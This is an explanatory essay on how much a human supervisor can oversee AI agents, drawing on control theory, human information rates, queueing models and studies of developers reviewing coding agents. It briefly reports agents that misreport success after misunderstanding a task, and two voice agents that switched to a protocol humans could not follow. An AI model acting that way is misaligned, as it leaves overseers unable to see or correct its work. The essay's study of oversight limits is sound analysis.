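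Even so, the average squared deviation grows without limit because of rare, long runs of missed messages. Each further miss halves the chance of a run but multiplies the squared deviation by 2.25, and half of 2.25 is more than one. The average size of the deviation stays bounded, because half of 1.5 is less than one. For the warehouse, where the gap doubles, the same calculation shows that the supervisor must miss fewer than one message in four to bound the average square, and fewer than one in two to bound only the average size. Okano and Ishii (2012), in *Data Rate Limitations for Stabilization of Uncertain Systems over Lossy Channels*, note that the tolerable share of lost messages, like the minimum data rate, depends on the product of the unstable growth factors.

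For such channels, Sahai and Mitter use *anytime capacity*. The receiver keeps revising its estimates of all past messages, and the probability that any message more than *d* steps old is still wrong must shrink at least as fast as 2^(−α*d*), up to a constant factor. The anytime capacity at reliability α is the highest rate at which the channel can meet this requirement. To keep the average of |*X*|^η bounded, where *X* is the deviation, a channel needs an anytime capacity of at least log₂ λ at reliability α = η log₂ λ.

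For the warehouse and the average square, λ and η are both 2, so α is 2 and the chance that a mistake remains uncorrected must fall by a factor of four every hour. The harm grows by the same factor, because the mistake doubles in size each hour and the harm is measured by its square. Shannon's capacity only requires that mistakes be rare after a long enough delay, and those few may never be corrected.

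A reviewer who never returns to decisions she has approved has the same weakness, because her mistakes keep compounding however accurate she is on new decisions. If she rechecked her past approvals every hour and caught more than three quarters of the surviving mistakes each time, she would meet the standard in the warehouse example, unless she kept missing the same ones.

Sahai and Mitter also compare the controller with a bystander who watches the same process, already under control, through an equally unreliable channel. If the bystander guesses zero whenever a message is lost, his average squared error stays bounded because his errors do not affect the process. An auditor who only reports on agents that someone else controls can therefore use a channel too unreliable for steering them.

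Attention also varies over time. *Data Rate Theorem for Stabilization Over Time-Varying Feedback Channels* (Minero, Franceschetti and colleagues, 2009) proves a version of the theorem for channels whose rate varies. Suppose the warehouse supervisor has a 50% chance of attending in any given hour, and takes in four bits when she attends and none otherwise. She averages two bits an hour, twice the minimum, yet the expected width of her range grows by about 6% an hour, because it doubles in a missed hour and shrinks only to an eighth in an attended one. If she instead attended every second hour, the range would stay bounded.

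### How well AI systems fit the assumptions

The theorem assumes linear dynamics, in which a deviation grows by the same factor whatever its size and the controller can apply a correction of any size. Many agent faults behave differently. The damage from a wrong setting stops growing once every file is corrupted, and deleting a database does all its damage immediately. A linear model also has no equivalent of restoring a backup.

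Control theorists have extended the theorem to non-linear systems, where holding a system at an equilibrium, keeping its state inside a given set, and recovering from any starting point are different problems. According to *Invariance Properties of Controlled Stochastic Nonlinear Systems under Information Constraints* (2019), the usual formula still gives the rate for holding a system at an equilibrium, using the growth factors of the system's linear approximation at that point. Oversight is closest to keeping the state inside a set, since essential variables only have to stay within bounds. *Invariance Feedback Entropy of Uncertain Control Systems* (2017) derives a minimum data rate for that problem, but using the result still requires a mathematical description of the system.

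The theorem also assumes that the controller knows the growth factors. If the warehouse gap is exactly 100 units and the factor is exactly 2, the supervisor knows that the gap will be 200 before any new disturbance. If the factor could be anything from 1.9 to 2.1, the gap could be anywhere from 190 to 210. Imperfect knowledge of the process therefore adds uncertainty, and adds more when the deviation is large. *Minimum data rate for stabilization of linear systems with parametric uncertainties* (2014) treats this case for parameters that lie within known limits. *Stabilizing a system with an unbounded random gain* (2018) shows that control can be possible even when the growth factor varies at random without an upper limit. But both results need some description of how the factor varies, and no such description is available for an AI agent.

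The third assumption, an ideal encoder and decoder, is the hardest to meet. Like Ashby's law, the theorem leaves out the work of arriving at the right message. *Agent Memory as Rate-Limited Filtering* (Guo and Guo, 2026), an unreviewed preprint, measured how much this work matters for language models. Each model read a log of events that granted or withdrew permissions, then judged whether a service could act now. The log contained everything needed for the answer. A 14-billion-parameter model scored 83% after eight events and 48% after 256 (guessing would score 50%). Given a list of the permissions currently in force instead of the log, it could tell permitted from forbidden cases almost perfectly at every log length.

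The model interpreted 35,743 of 35,744 lines correctly when it saw them one at a time, but when it had to keep its own running summary, it did no better than chance after 256 events. The final summaries left about a third of the allowed space empty, and only 8 of 80 mentioned the permission in question. Guo and Guo calculate that the task needed far fewer bits of memory than any limit they tested. A much larger model scored 87% on logs of 1,024 events and 99% when it worked from the list of current permissions. The study did not test people, but a supervisor who works from raw logs has the same task. She could fail even if the theorem's minimum were well within her capacity.

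### Attempts to apply the theorem to supervision

No published work appears to use the theorem to calculate how many bits per second a human supervisor of AI systems would need. Doing so would require measuring how fast uncorrected faults grow and how many grow independently. Engineers have studied people who steer unstable physical systems by hand, and *Information-Theoretic Performance Limitations of Feedback Control* (2019) cites one such study, on information rates in manual control with time delays. However, steering by hand differs greatly from judging an agent's work.

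Two recent papers extend the theorem to thinking systems in general. The journal article *Still No Free Lunch* (2025) compares control to driving fast on a twisting, potholed road, where the driver has to steer, brake and change gear faster than hazards appear. It applies the idea to anything that needs a regulator, including high-frequency trading systems and human institutions under the rule of law. The article then replaces bits per second with a single resource index that combines communication, sensing and material supplies, and uses it to work out when a system of *n* interacting modules stays stable. The threshold rises as the logarithm of *n* under one assumed probability distribution and as a power of *n* under another, so the result depends heavily on the choice of distribution, which the article does not test against data.

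*Beyond Index Hacking* (2026), a related preprint, applies the theorem to pairs of interacting agents with AI safety in mind. It argues that AI safety has plenty of theory and measurement but almost no "identifiable coupling between them". Others would have to build statistical tools from its models.

*Action-Directed Information for Distributed Control and Agentic Interaction* (2026), another preprint, uses the theorem only as motivation and states that its simulation does not establish the result. It also notes that a system can remain predictable while following the wrong path after a fault, like the agent that deletes the customer database every night.

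Other work on AI oversight models a limited channel but not the growth of errors. Wang and colleagues advise engineers to check the regulator's channel before they improve the decision rule, but they do not give the process a growth rate, so their bound cannot show how fast the channel must be. *The Alignment Bottleneck* (2025) treats human feedback as a channel limited by the smaller of two capacities, people's capacity to form a judgement and their capacity to express it. *Minimal Oversight* (2026) proves a capacity theorem for delegated tasks in which a supervisor spends resources to make some of the work more reliable. In both papers an error stays the same size, whereas in the warehouse it would have doubled within the hour.

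## How many bits per second a person can process

The rate of ten bits per second, which limited the warehouse supervisor to 36,000 independent deviations, comes from *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, a commentary by Zheng and Meister (2024). They converted other researchers' measurements of typing, speech, games and memory contests into bits per second, and every result fell between 2 and 50.

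### From keystrokes to bits

Anyone who films a person closely enough can make her behaviour look as rich in information as they like, because every tremor counts as a different action. Zheng and Meister avoid this by fixing a task. If a typist strikes a key a millisecond late, the text comes out the same, so they treat the delay as noise. The rate is then

*I* = *H*(A) − *H*(A|C),

where A is what the person does in the next second, C is the task together with everything she has done so far, and *H*(A|C) is the variation that the context does not explain.

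An advanced typist copying a manuscript produces 120 words a minute, or ten characters a second. If the 26 letters and the space were equally likely, each character would carry 4.75 bits and she would produce about 48 bits per second. But English is so predictable that a character carries only about one bit, so her rate is about ten bits per second. If she makes no errors, the manuscript determines every keystroke and nothing has to be subtracted from this rate. Typists rely on the predictability of English and slow down sharply when they copy random characters.

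Zheng and Meister use a Rubik's cube contest to argue that slow fingers don't explain the low rate. Players study a scrambled cube and then solve it blindfolded. One record holder studied the cube for about 5.5 seconds, hardly needing his hands. The cube has about 4.3 × 10¹⁹ possible arrangements, or 65 bits, so he took in 11.8 bits per second. In *Explaining ‘the largest unexplained number in brain science’*, The Transmitter's interview with both researchers, Meister concludes that neither the fingers nor the voice is a tight bottleneck.

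The survey gives these rates:

| Activity | Basis of the estimate | Bits per second |
|---|---|---|
| Memorising binary digits | 1,467 digits in five minutes | 4.9 |
| Pressing the key that matches a light | reaction times | about 5 |
| Tetris | placements of pieces by top players | about 7 |
| Typing English | 120 words a minute | 10 |
| StarCraft, a fast strategy game | actions per minute by professionals | 10 |
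| Moving a hand between targets | speed and accuracy | 10–12 |
| Studying a Rubik's cube | 65 bits in 5.5 seconds | 11.8 |
| Listening to English | 160 words a minute | about 13 |
| Memorising a deck of cards | 226 bits in 12.74 seconds | 17.7 |
| Reading English | 28 to 45 characters a second | 28–45 |
| Speaking, in 17 languages | information density times speed | 39 |
| Recognising drawings | about two objects in half a second | 30–50 |

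Some entries are rough. For Tetris, Zheng and Meister assume up to 36 placements for a piece and three to four pieces a second, which gives 16 to 21 bits per second, not the listed 7. For StarCraft, they assume that an action carries one bit, as an English character does. They consider such estimates reliable to within a factor of two. They chose tasks with some criterion for correct performance because they could not otherwise separate signal from noise. Many oversight decisions lack such a criterion. For example, two competent reviewers may disagree about whether an agent's change to a codebase was acceptable.

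Sensory input is far larger. A cone cell in the eye can transmit about 270 bits per second, and an eye has six million of them, for a total of about 1.6 billion. Zheng and Meister put the ratio of sensory input to behavioural output at about a hundred million. The amount of information falls along the visual pathway. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model*, a preprint by Xie and Alanwar (2026), cites an estimate of ten million bits per second leaving the retina. *The restless brain*, a journal article about the brain's spontaneous activity, puts that figure at one million and estimates that only ten thousand reach the input layer of the visual cortex, which is still a thousand times what the typist uses.

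### Reaction times and the cost of a bit

Psychologists began measuring people as communication channels soon after Shannon published his theory. In 1952 William Hick asked participants to press the key that matched whichever of two to ten lamps lit up. Reaction time rose with the logarithm of the number of lamps. Vertegaal, Tarun and colleagues (2025), in *Interactive Inference*, write Hick's law as

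*RT* = *a* + *b* log₂(*n* + 1),

where *n* is the number of alternatives, *b* the time per bit and *a* a fixed delay. Ray Hyman repeated the experiment in 1953 and found a rate of about five bits per second, so *b* is about 200 milliseconds. Going from three lamps to seven raises the logarithm from two to three and should therefore add about 200 milliseconds.

Paul Fitts applied the same reasoning to movement in 1954. In the version that Vertegaal and colleagues give, the time to reach a target of width *W* at distance *A* is

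*MT* = *a* + *b* log₂(*A*/*W* + 1).

Reaching a button two centimetres wide and thirty centimetres away has a difficulty of four bits. Fitts's practised participants managed 10 to 12 bits per second, so this movement would take them about 0.4 seconds. *Information Rate in Humans during Visuomotor Tracking* notes that, counterintuitively, the rate stays roughly constant as choices and movements get harder and take longer.

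George Miller's 1956 article on "the magical number seven" describes a limit in bits per judgement, not per second. Experimenters presented stimuli, such as tones or lines, chosen at random from a set and asked participants to identify each one. According to *Form and Function in Information for Visual Perception*, capacities in such experiments averaged about 2.5 bits, which is enough to tell about six categories apart. A reviewer who scores the risk of agents' actions from 1 to 100 by feel may likewise be using only a handful of levels, although actions differ from one another in more ways than tones or lines do.

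In a more recent experiment, reaction time rose much less with each bit. Lynn, Papadopoulos and colleagues (2019), in *Human information processing in complex networks*, showed participants a sequence of 1,500 patterns, each a row of squares, and asked them to press the matching keys. The sequence followed a random walk on a network, so the number of patterns that could come next varied. Each extra bit of surprise added 32 milliseconds to the reaction time and raised errors by 0.3%. One bit per 32 milliseconds is 31 bits per second, but that rate leaves out the fixed part of each reaction time. If the fixed part were 600 milliseconds, a two-bit pattern would take 664 milliseconds and the person would process about three bits per second.

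Lynn and colleagues also compared networks in which every step carried the same number of bits. Reaction times still differed, because participants had inexact expectations about what would come next. In their model, the information a person perceives is the entropy of the sequence plus a penalty for wrong expectations. About 10% of participants had exact expectations, and 21% had expectations that did not resemble the real pattern. Lynn and colleagues did not test anything like a log, but by the same reasoning, a supervisor who misjudges how an agent usually behaves would find its log more surprising, and slower to read, than a colleague who knows the agent well.

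### Disputes over the figure

Britton Sauerbrei, a neuroscientist at Case Western Reserve University, told The New York Times (2024) that Zheng and Meister had left out the unconscious signals people use to stand, walk or recover from a trip. He said including them would give "a vastly higher bit rate", but he found the argument "pretty airtight" for conscious tasks and memories.

Zheng and Meister discuss a different kind of unconscious processing, in which the visual system gradually learns the statistics of what the eyes see. Experimenters raised kittens surrounded by vertical stripes, which narrowed the range of orientations they saw from 180 degrees to about 40. Even if the kittens' brains adapted perfectly, they learned only about two bits, or log₂(180/40). This example does not answer Sauerbrei's objection, because keeping one's balance needs a continuous stream of corrections. But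 supervising an agent depends on conscious reading and judgement, so the figure still applies to oversight.

People also report taking in far more than ten bits at a glance. Zheng and Meister attribute this to "subjective inflation", the impression that the whole visual scene is sharp when only the centre of gaze is. Someone facing a wall of dashboards can look at any panel, and may feel afterwards that she has watched them all.

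The strongest contrary measurement that Zheng and Meister discuss involves one person who seemed to combine two random-dot images seen on different days, which would have required about 100 bits per second. They doubt the result because no supporting reports have followed, and they note that champions at memorising binary digits are much slower.

Jiang (2026), in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds*, a preprint on brain implants, notes that all the measurements come from people acting through their bodies, so they do not rule out a faster stream of plans or meanings inside the head. Jiang considers the size of any such stream an open empirical question. He also suggests that the measured rate is so low because only choices count towards it. A cube solver chooses which face to turn, and trained movements, reflexes and touch handle the rest. Similarly, a short remark can convey a great deal to a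 listener who shares the speaker's background. An instruction such as "do it the way we did the billing service" carries few bits, but it can direct hours of an agent's work if the agent has the right context.

### Ten, forty, sixty and more

Other writers give higher figures, mostly because they count something else. The figure of 39 bits per second for speech is information density multiplied by speaking speed, and Zheng and Meister note that this ignores much of the redundancy in language. Xie and Alanwar cite a 1980s table with a maximum of about 40 bits per second for conscious processing, and another author's estimates of 52 for cognition, 35 for speech and 18 for text. Biswas, Gupta and Mukherjee (2026), in *You Are in Control of Your State*, give 40 to 60 for conscious processing, a range taken from earlier publications. *The restless brain* estimates conscious awareness at 100 or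 less, counting what people see whether or not they act on it.

Paradromics, a company that makes brain implants, calculates a still larger figure of about 465 bits per second for describing a person's posture, based on 14 groups of joints with ten positions each, sampled ten times a second. The calculation treats every position as a separate message, but for someone at a keyboard, nearly all of those positions lead to the same text. Ashby made a similar distinction in his insect exercise, where he counted only the dangers and left out the rest of the meadow.

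Estimates of how many bits per second a person processes while reading depend on the method. Zheng and Meister's 28 to 45 bits per second comes from eye movements, with seven to nine letters per fixation and 200 to 250 milliseconds per fixation. At five letters a word, that is 336 to 540 words a minute. Xie and Alanwar cite a measured speed of 238 words a minute for non-fiction, which gives about 20 bits per second at one bit per letter. For a supervisor, 20 bits per second is the better guide to how fast she can take in prose, and ten is a fair guide to how fast she can express decisions.

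### A hundred and twenty verdicts a second

Suppose that one in a hundred of an agent's actions is bad and a reviewer approves or blocks each one. A perfect verdict carries

*H* = −0.01 log₂ 0.01 − 0.99 log₂ 0.99 ≈ 0.08 bits.

At ten bits per second, she could deliver about 124 perfect verdicts a second, or nearly 450,000 an hour.

A person could not pick out the bad actions among 124 every second, but the arithmetic is sound, and she could report them that fast if she knew which they were. She would not press a button for each action, since one press takes hundreds of milliseconds. She would call out only the bad ones. On average, just over one action in 124 is bad, and naming it takes about seven bits, roughly what a person can say in a second.

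The reviewer in the opening section spends thirty seconds on each verdict. Even if every verdict were correct, she would deliver about 0.003 bits per second, less than 1/3,000 of the supposed ceiling. Output rate is therefore a valid upper bound on her oversight capacity, but too loose to be useful.

The evidence she must read sets a tighter limit. If each action comes with a hundred-word description of what the agent did and why, she reads around 500 bits of text per action, at about one bit per character. That is some 6,000 bits for every bit in her verdict. At 238 words a minute, reading the description takes 25 seconds, not counting the time to think about it or open a file. The number of actions she can judge in an hour depends on how much she must read for each, and the time per item varies greatly between kinds of review.

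An overseer's bit rate also does not measure whether she understands what she reads. Zheng and Meister's figures come from tasks such as copying, where the typist does not need to know what the manuscript means. A reviewer may read every word of a log at full speed and still not see that a command will delete the wrong table. The survey gives no rate for this kind of understanding.

### Reading a log and writing one

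At 238 words a minute, a person reads about four words a second, so she can't keep up with a single agent that writes faster than that, even if she never pauses. An agent's writing speed depends on the model, the hardware and the time it spends waiting for tools.

The five coding agents in the opening section each took an action every twenty seconds. If each action adds a hundred words to a log, the five agents together write 1,500 words a minute, or 720,000 words in an eight-hour day. The developer would need about fifty hours to read them. Zheng and Meister mention speed readers who reach 700 words a minute with some loss of comprehension, and even at that speed the reading would take 17 hours.

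Logs are probably slower to read than non-fiction, because they contain file paths, identifiers and numbers that a reader cannot guess from context. An eight-character random hexadecimal code, for example, holds 32 bits. Experienced readers skip messages that repeat often, such as standard status messages, so they may miss a bad action that appears among them.

The comparison also assumes that agents write in a language people can read. Xie and Alanwar describe a 2025 demonstration in which two voice agents confirmed that they were both AIs, then switched from English to a modem-like acoustic protocol that no human listener could follow. They argue that the pace of human language matches human cognition, and that machines have no such limit. An overseer of such agents needs a translation before her reading speed matters, and she can't check the translation by reading the original.

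### Practice, displays and implants

Practice helps people reach the rates in the table, but there is little sign that it takes them far beyond. The memory champions, professional gamers and record-holding cube solvers in the survey had practised for years, yet they process only about 5 to 18 bits per second. Vertegaal and colleagues give the usual formula for the time a task takes after *x* attempts, *T* = *ax*^(−*b*) + *c*, where *c* is the minimum time, which practice cannot reduce. Experts do get better at predicting what comes next. A typist is fast on English because she has learned its patterns, and a reviewer who knows a codebase can likewise pass quickly over what she expects.

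A supervisor has to take things in one at a time. Zheng and Meister report that people given two competing tasks show a delay before they can perform the second, and that even chess grandmasters consider possible moves one after another. Adding screens therefore doesn't let a supervisor read several logs at once.

A better display can help a reviewer a great deal by changing which bits reach her. Zheng and Meister note that companies spent decades trying to send raw camera images into the eye through implanted electrodes, and the patients remained legally blind. Since a person extracts only about ten bits per second from a scene, they suggest that a computer describe the objects and people in it aloud. The language models that Guo and Guo tested did much better with a list of current permissions than with the full log of events, and a human reviewer would probably benefit in the same way.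 If a summary reduces a hundred words to ten, reading time falls tenfold, a larger gain than practice seems likely to offer. But the reviewer then depends on the summary to have kept the words that mattered.

Elon Musk founded the brain-implant company Neuralink partly because he believes people have a "bandwidth problem" in communicating with AI. Zheng and Meister predict that his brain would communicate with the computer at about ten bits per second, so he could just as well use a telephone. The implants they cite are slower. One decodes imagined handwriting at 90 characters a minute, or 1.5 bits per second, and another decodes attempted speech at up to 62 words a minute, about half the typist's speed. These devices can transform the lives of paralysed people who cannot speak, but they offer no advantage to a healthy supervisor who can type and talk. Paradromics, which has a commercial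 interest in faster interfaces, concedes that sending more data to the senses is unlikely to make people think faster.

Jiang expects real but diminishing gains from implants. He distinguishes the signals an implant can record, the mental states a computer can decode, and what a person has selected and confirmed as her own. Better electrodes improve recording and decoding, but confirmation is still limited by the speed of attention, and confirmation matters most for an overseer. An implant might detect that she is about to approve an action before she presses the button, but people often prepare an action and then hold back. A system that acted on the early signal would save a fraction of a second but remove her chance to change her mind.

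## How many decisions or agents one supervisor can handle

Counting hours gives a tighter limit on a reviewer than counting bits. Suppose that *V* cases need review in some period, that each takes *L* of reviewer time, and that the reviewers have *C* of time between them. They can check every case properly only if

*V* × *L* ≤ *C*.

This throughput condition is the starting point of *Flow-by-Flow* (Naito, 2026), a preprint on fields where anyone may submit work, such as patent examination and peer review. The developer whose five agents take 900 actions an hour falls far short of it, with a coverage, *C*/(*VL*), of 13%.

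When coverage falls below 100%, reviewers either skip some cases or look at each less carefully, and the probability *d* of catching an error drops. If a share *p* of cases contains an error, reviewers catch *Vpd* errors and miss *Vp*(1 − *d*), but the institution sees only the errors they catch. Suppose 5% of actions are faulty, and the developer reads 120 randomly chosen actions an hour and catches 90% of the faults among them. She catches about five faults an hour and misses about 40. If the agents double their pace, she still catches about five but misses about 85, so her record of caught faults stays the same.

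Naito divides review time into triage (working out whether a passage is a fact, an inference or an opinion, and so which standard applies), judgment, and response, such as drafting a reasoned rejection. A more accurate AI system may shorten judgment, but if it also produces more work that is acceptable, people have more to respond to. Naito describes the condition as an uncalibrated hypothesis about institutions. The best evidence the preprint cites comes from patent offices. Examiners whose promotions left them fewer hours per application searched less and granted more patents, and those patents were less often valid.

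### Why queues form before the limit

Delays can be long even when the throughput condition is met on average. Suppose a reviewer completes ten reviews an hour on average, cases arrive at random, and the time already spent on a review does not help predict how much longer it will take. Her *utilisation* is the share of her time that arriving work would fill, or λ/μ, where λ is the number of cases arriving per hour and μ is the number she can complete per hour.

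Let *T* be the average time a case spends in the system, including its own review. Since λ cases arrive each hour and each stays for *T* hours, a new case finds λ*T* others there on average. Each of those takes 1/μ hours, and so does the new case, so

*T* = (λ*T* + 1)/μ, which gives *T* = 1/(μ − λ).

| Cases arriving per hour | Utilisation | Average number of cases present | Average time in the system |
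|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 80% | 4 | 30 minutes |
| 9 | 90% | 9 | 1 hour |
| 9.9 | 99% | 99 | 10 hours |

Each review takes six minutes on average in every row. Cases wait because they arrive unevenly and the reviewer cannot save idle time for the next rush. If a case arrived exactly every six and a half minutes and each review took exactly six, no case would wait. With random arrivals but reviews of exactly six minutes, the average time from arrival to completion at nine cases an hour falls from 60 minutes to 33. Sharing a queue helps about as much. When two reviewers take eighteen cases an hour from one queue, the average is 32 minutes, compared with 60 if each has a separate queue of nine an hour. Agents that start similar tasks together would probably also finish together, and such bursts lengthen the wait.

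For agents that act without approval, waiting adds to the response delay, and faults can grow in the meantime. Suppose the cases in the queue are faults that double every hour, like the gap in the warehouse. At eight cases an hour, a fault grows by a factor of 1.5 on average before the reviewer has dealt with it, and at nine by a factor of 3.3. Above about 9.3 cases an hour, the average is infinite because a few faults wait so long that they outweigh all the rest. At that rate the reviewer is 93% busy and still meets the throughput condition. The calculation assumes that she keeps working at the same speed and accuracy, but a real reviewer with ninety cases waiting may hurry and miss more.

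### A threshold that moves with the backlog

A reviewer need not see every case. *Operating Imperfect AI* (Wang and Rachev, 2026, preprint) models software that decides, case by case, whether to accept an AI system's decision or escalate it to a human. The model's state consists of the backlog *q* (the number of cases waiting or under review) and the AI system's current reliability θ. Reliability can switch from normal to "drift", a period when the incoming cases have changed and the system makes more serious mistakes.

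Each case arrives with a risk score *s* between 0 and 1. Accepting the AI system's decision has an expected error cost *c*(*s*, θ). Escalating costs a fixed amount *c*ₕ for the review and also delays every later case. The cheapest policy is to escalate when

*c*(*s*, θ) ≥ *c*ₕ + [*V*(*q* + 1, θ) − *V*(*q*, θ)],

where *V* is now the total future cost expected from a given state. The bracket is the price of adding one more case to the backlog, and it rises as the backlog grows. In Wang and Rachev's simulation, a review costs 2 and an accepted decision costs 50*s*² in normal times. If the bracket is 1, the software escalates cases with a risk score above about 0.24. If a long backlog pushes the bracket to 6, the threshold rises to 0.40. In a spell of drift the error cost doubles to 100*s*², and the same two thresholds fall to 0.17 and 0.28.

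Wang and Rachev state as a theorem that the threshold rises with the backlog. They argue one step of the proof partly by intuition, but operations researchers have known similar results since the 1960s for queues that can turn customers away. The result that the threshold falls during drift needs an extra assumption. Drift makes future escalations more likely, which increases the value of reviewer time, so the threshold falls only if the increase in losses from errors outweighs that effect.

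Moving the threshold cannot always keep the backlog under control, because some cases are too risky to leave to the AI system however long the queue. Suppose ten cases arrive each minute and the reviewers can handle six. Four a minute must go to a human in normal times, and eight during drift. If drift takes up a fifth of the time, the required reviews average 4.8 a minute, so the backlog grows during each spell of drift and clears afterwards. If drift takes up more than half the time, the average exceeds six, and either the backlog keeps growing or the AI system decides cases that it should not.

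Wang and Rachev simulated a content-moderation service with ten posts a minute and five reviewers, and compared three rules:

| Escalation rule | Average cost | Average backlog | Severe errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| One fixed threshold | 58.37 | 0.22 | 40.85% |
| Threshold that follows the backlog | 27.00 | 5.78 | 4.65% |
| Threshold that follows backlog and drift | 26.05 | 6.14 | 2.54% |

Their main result is a 55% saving over the fixed threshold, but that threshold was a weak baseline. The backlog includes posts under review, so an average of 0.22 means that the five reviewers were busy less than 5% of the time. A fixed threshold that sent them more work would probably have done much better. The other two rows are more informative. Reacting to drift as well as to the backlog cut costs by only 3.5%, but it nearly halved severe errors. The paper also gives the reviewers' combined capacity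 as 7.5 posts a minute, although five people reviewing 1.2 each would handle only six. Its reviewers never tire or make mistakes, which Wang and Rachev name as a limitation.

### Fan-out

Researchers who study people controlling robots ask how many machines one person can run. Their measure is *fan-out*, which Dan Olsen and Michael Goodrich proposed in 2003. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023) gives it as

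*FO* = (*NT* + *IT*)/*IT*.

Neglect time, *NT*, is how long an agent can run unattended before its performance drops below an acceptable level, and interaction time, *IT*, is how long each contact with the supervisor takes. Fan-out, the number of agents one supervisor can handle, is (*NT* + *IT*)/*IT*. If an agent can run for ten minutes and each contact takes two and a half, each agent takes up a fifth of the supervisor's time, so the fan-out is 12.5/2.5 = 5. This is the throughput condition with utilisation at 100%.

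At that point agents start to wait for her. If the five agents need attention at irregular moments, with the same kind of randomness as in the review queue, each waits about three minutes per contact. On average 3.2 of them are running, compared with four under a perfect schedule. A sixth agent raises the average to 3.5. The average cannot exceed four however many agents are added, because the supervisor can make at most 24 contacts an hour and each one keeps an agent running for ten minutes. These agents stop when they need her, so the queue can never be longer than the number of agents, and overloading her leaves some of them idle. If they kept working without her, faults would go uncorrected.

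Mary Cummings, an engineer who studies human control of uncrewed aircraft, and her colleagues corrected the formula by adding a waiting time, *WT*:

*FO* = *NT*/(*IT* + *WT*) + 1.

Waiting time includes time in the queue and time when a machine needs help but the operator has not noticed. In the example, an average wait of 1.5 minutes lowers the fan-out from 5 to 3.5.

### What people have managed with robots and drones

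Olsen and Wood had people direct simulated robots in a search task. The benefit of extra robots levelled off at about eight, according to *Crowdsourcing Swarm Manipulation Experiments* (2014). That paper found no such plateau in some of its own tasks with large swarms. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* cites earlier work in which one operator commanded eight to twelve robots. *Plan or not* (2014) found much lower figures in a search-and-rescue task, with a fan-out of 2.30 for robots that could plan and 1.66 for those that could not. By the fan-out formula, one robot took up about 43% of a person's time if it could plan and 60% if not.

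Several larger figures are calculations. *FleetScape* (2026), a study of drone inspection, timed pilots in trial runs. Each drone needed attention about every 263 seconds, and taking manual control took about 38 seconds, including five to regain a sense of the situation. If every contact took that long, one pilot could manage about seven drones. The researchers used their own estimate, which also covered other kinds of contact, to choose fleets of 5, 10 and 15 for the main study.

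*Reverse to Advance* (2026) estimates that one person could look after ten robots practising manual tasks, such as handling test tubes, and be busy 8.5% to 30.8% of the time. For the most demanding task, dividing running time by contact time would give a maximum of 32 robots per person. But the estimate comes from timing one robot, and the paper warns that averages don't limit how many alerts can come at once or how long the waits can be.

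*Non-Prehensile Manipulation in Clutter with Human-In-The-Loop* (2019) tested having one person guide four robots at once as they reached for objects on crowded surfaces. The person spent at most 25 minutes on twenty scenes, compared with 100 minutes when the robots worked one after another. However, the robots took slightly longer to plan and succeeded less often when they shared the person's attention.

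These spans transfer poorly to agents built on language models. A drone that loses its GPS signal triggers a warning, whereas an agent that has misunderstood its task may carry on and report success. Its neglect time then ends when the mistake starts to matter, but the supervisor gets no alert. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper, treats as an open question how many AI agents an expert can reliably oversee without excessive fatigue or too many errors. It borrows the term *span of control* from management research, where it means the number of subordinates one manager directly supervises. Studies of human organisations found that the best span depends on the goal and the field, and Tomašev and colleagues expect critical tasks to justify closer and costlier oversight. A manager with too wide a span can add a layer of supervisors, though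 something may be lost at each layer.

### How often deployed agents stop for a person

Organisations that use agents already limit how far they run alone. *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 306 people who build agents and analysed the 86 responses that described systems in pilot or production use. Of the 60 respondents who answered a question about autonomy, 68% said their agents run for about ten steps at most before a person intervenes, and 47% said fewer than five. The 68% figure refers to "at most 10" steps in the paper's abstract and "fewer than 10" in its main text.

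Having an agent stop less often saves a supervisor's time only if she can check several steps together faster than she could check them one by one. Suppose a step takes the agent 20 seconds and checking it takes the supervisor 30. If the agent stops after every step, the fan-out is 50/30, or about 1.7. If it stops after ten steps and she checks each one, the fan-out is 500/300, which is the same. If she can check all ten together in 30 seconds, for instance by reading a good summary or looking only at the result, the fan-out rises to 230/30, or about 7.7.

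Pan and colleagues also report that 74% of deployed agents depend primarily on human evaluation. That figure comes from 31 responses to a question that allowed several answers, so it shows how many teams use human evaluation, not how many rely on it most. It also includes checks during development. Of the respondents, 52% used a language model as a judge, and every interviewed team that did so combined it with human review.

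Many of these systems can tolerate a queue. Among respondents, 66% accept response times of minutes or longer, and some interviewed teams process requests hourly or overnight, so a half-hour wait for approval may matter little to them. Other teams limit the harm an unreviewed action could do. In one case, agents that investigate software incidents can read the production system but not change it, and they write reports for engineers. Respondents came largely from agent-building events and the researchers' professional networks, and the data end in November 2025. Pan and colleagues advise against treating the percentages as fixed estimates of how common each practice is.

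### How developers and scientists find the time

Interviews give some idea of what supervisors do when they cannot check everything. In July and August 2025, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu interviewed 17 developers who use coding agents, 12 of them at Microsoft, where the researchers also work (*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, 2026). The developers oversaw agents in four ways: setting limits and standing instructions beforehand, planning tasks with the agent, occasionally watching it work, and reviewing the results.

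The developers seldom watched their agents work. Most gave agents small tasks that finished quickly, and noticed trouble from crude signs such as an unusually long run. Some found that redirecting a confused agent did not work, so they stopped it, rewrote the prompt and started again. Small tasks shorten neglect time, but the developers accepted that because the resulting code was easier to review.

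Review took more effort than the amount of code would suggest. Developers found that code they had not written took longer to understand, and after each correction some felt they had to reread everything in case the agent had changed something else. If a change takes twenty minutes to review and needs three rounds, it uses an hour of the reviewer's time. One developer still read and approved every line in serious projects, but another said that examining every step was "not scalable if I have to move fast".

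Many therefore took shortcuts. They checked the agent's plan and assumed that it had followed the plan, treated passing tests as proof that the code was correct, or skimmed outputs and explanations. When the material was unfamiliar, some simply trusted the agent, and one gained confidence when two different agents gave similar answers, although two agents can make the same mistake. Each shortcut reduces *L*, so a supervisor can meet the throughput condition, but with a lower standard of review. Interviews cannot show how many errors the shortcuts let through, and people who delegate longer tasks may work differently.

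In *The Oversight Fallacy*, a report from the research institute Data & Society, Passi and Singh (2026) describe a computational biology laboratory that tests agents on routine research tasks. Samir Passi worked on both studies, so they are not fully independent. Passi and Singh argue that a supervisor can intervene effectively only if she knows what the system can and cannot do, can observe what it is doing, and has real control over it. They think agent builders tend to provide ways to intervene, such as approval prompts, but neglect the knowledge and observation that supervisors need to use them well.

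In one test, five cooperating agents exchanged 90 messages to answer a question about the birthplaces of US presidents, producing a log of 7,230 words. At 238 words a minute, a person would need about half an hour to read it, so a reviewer who read such logs in full could check about two answers an hour. Checking only the answer would be much faster.

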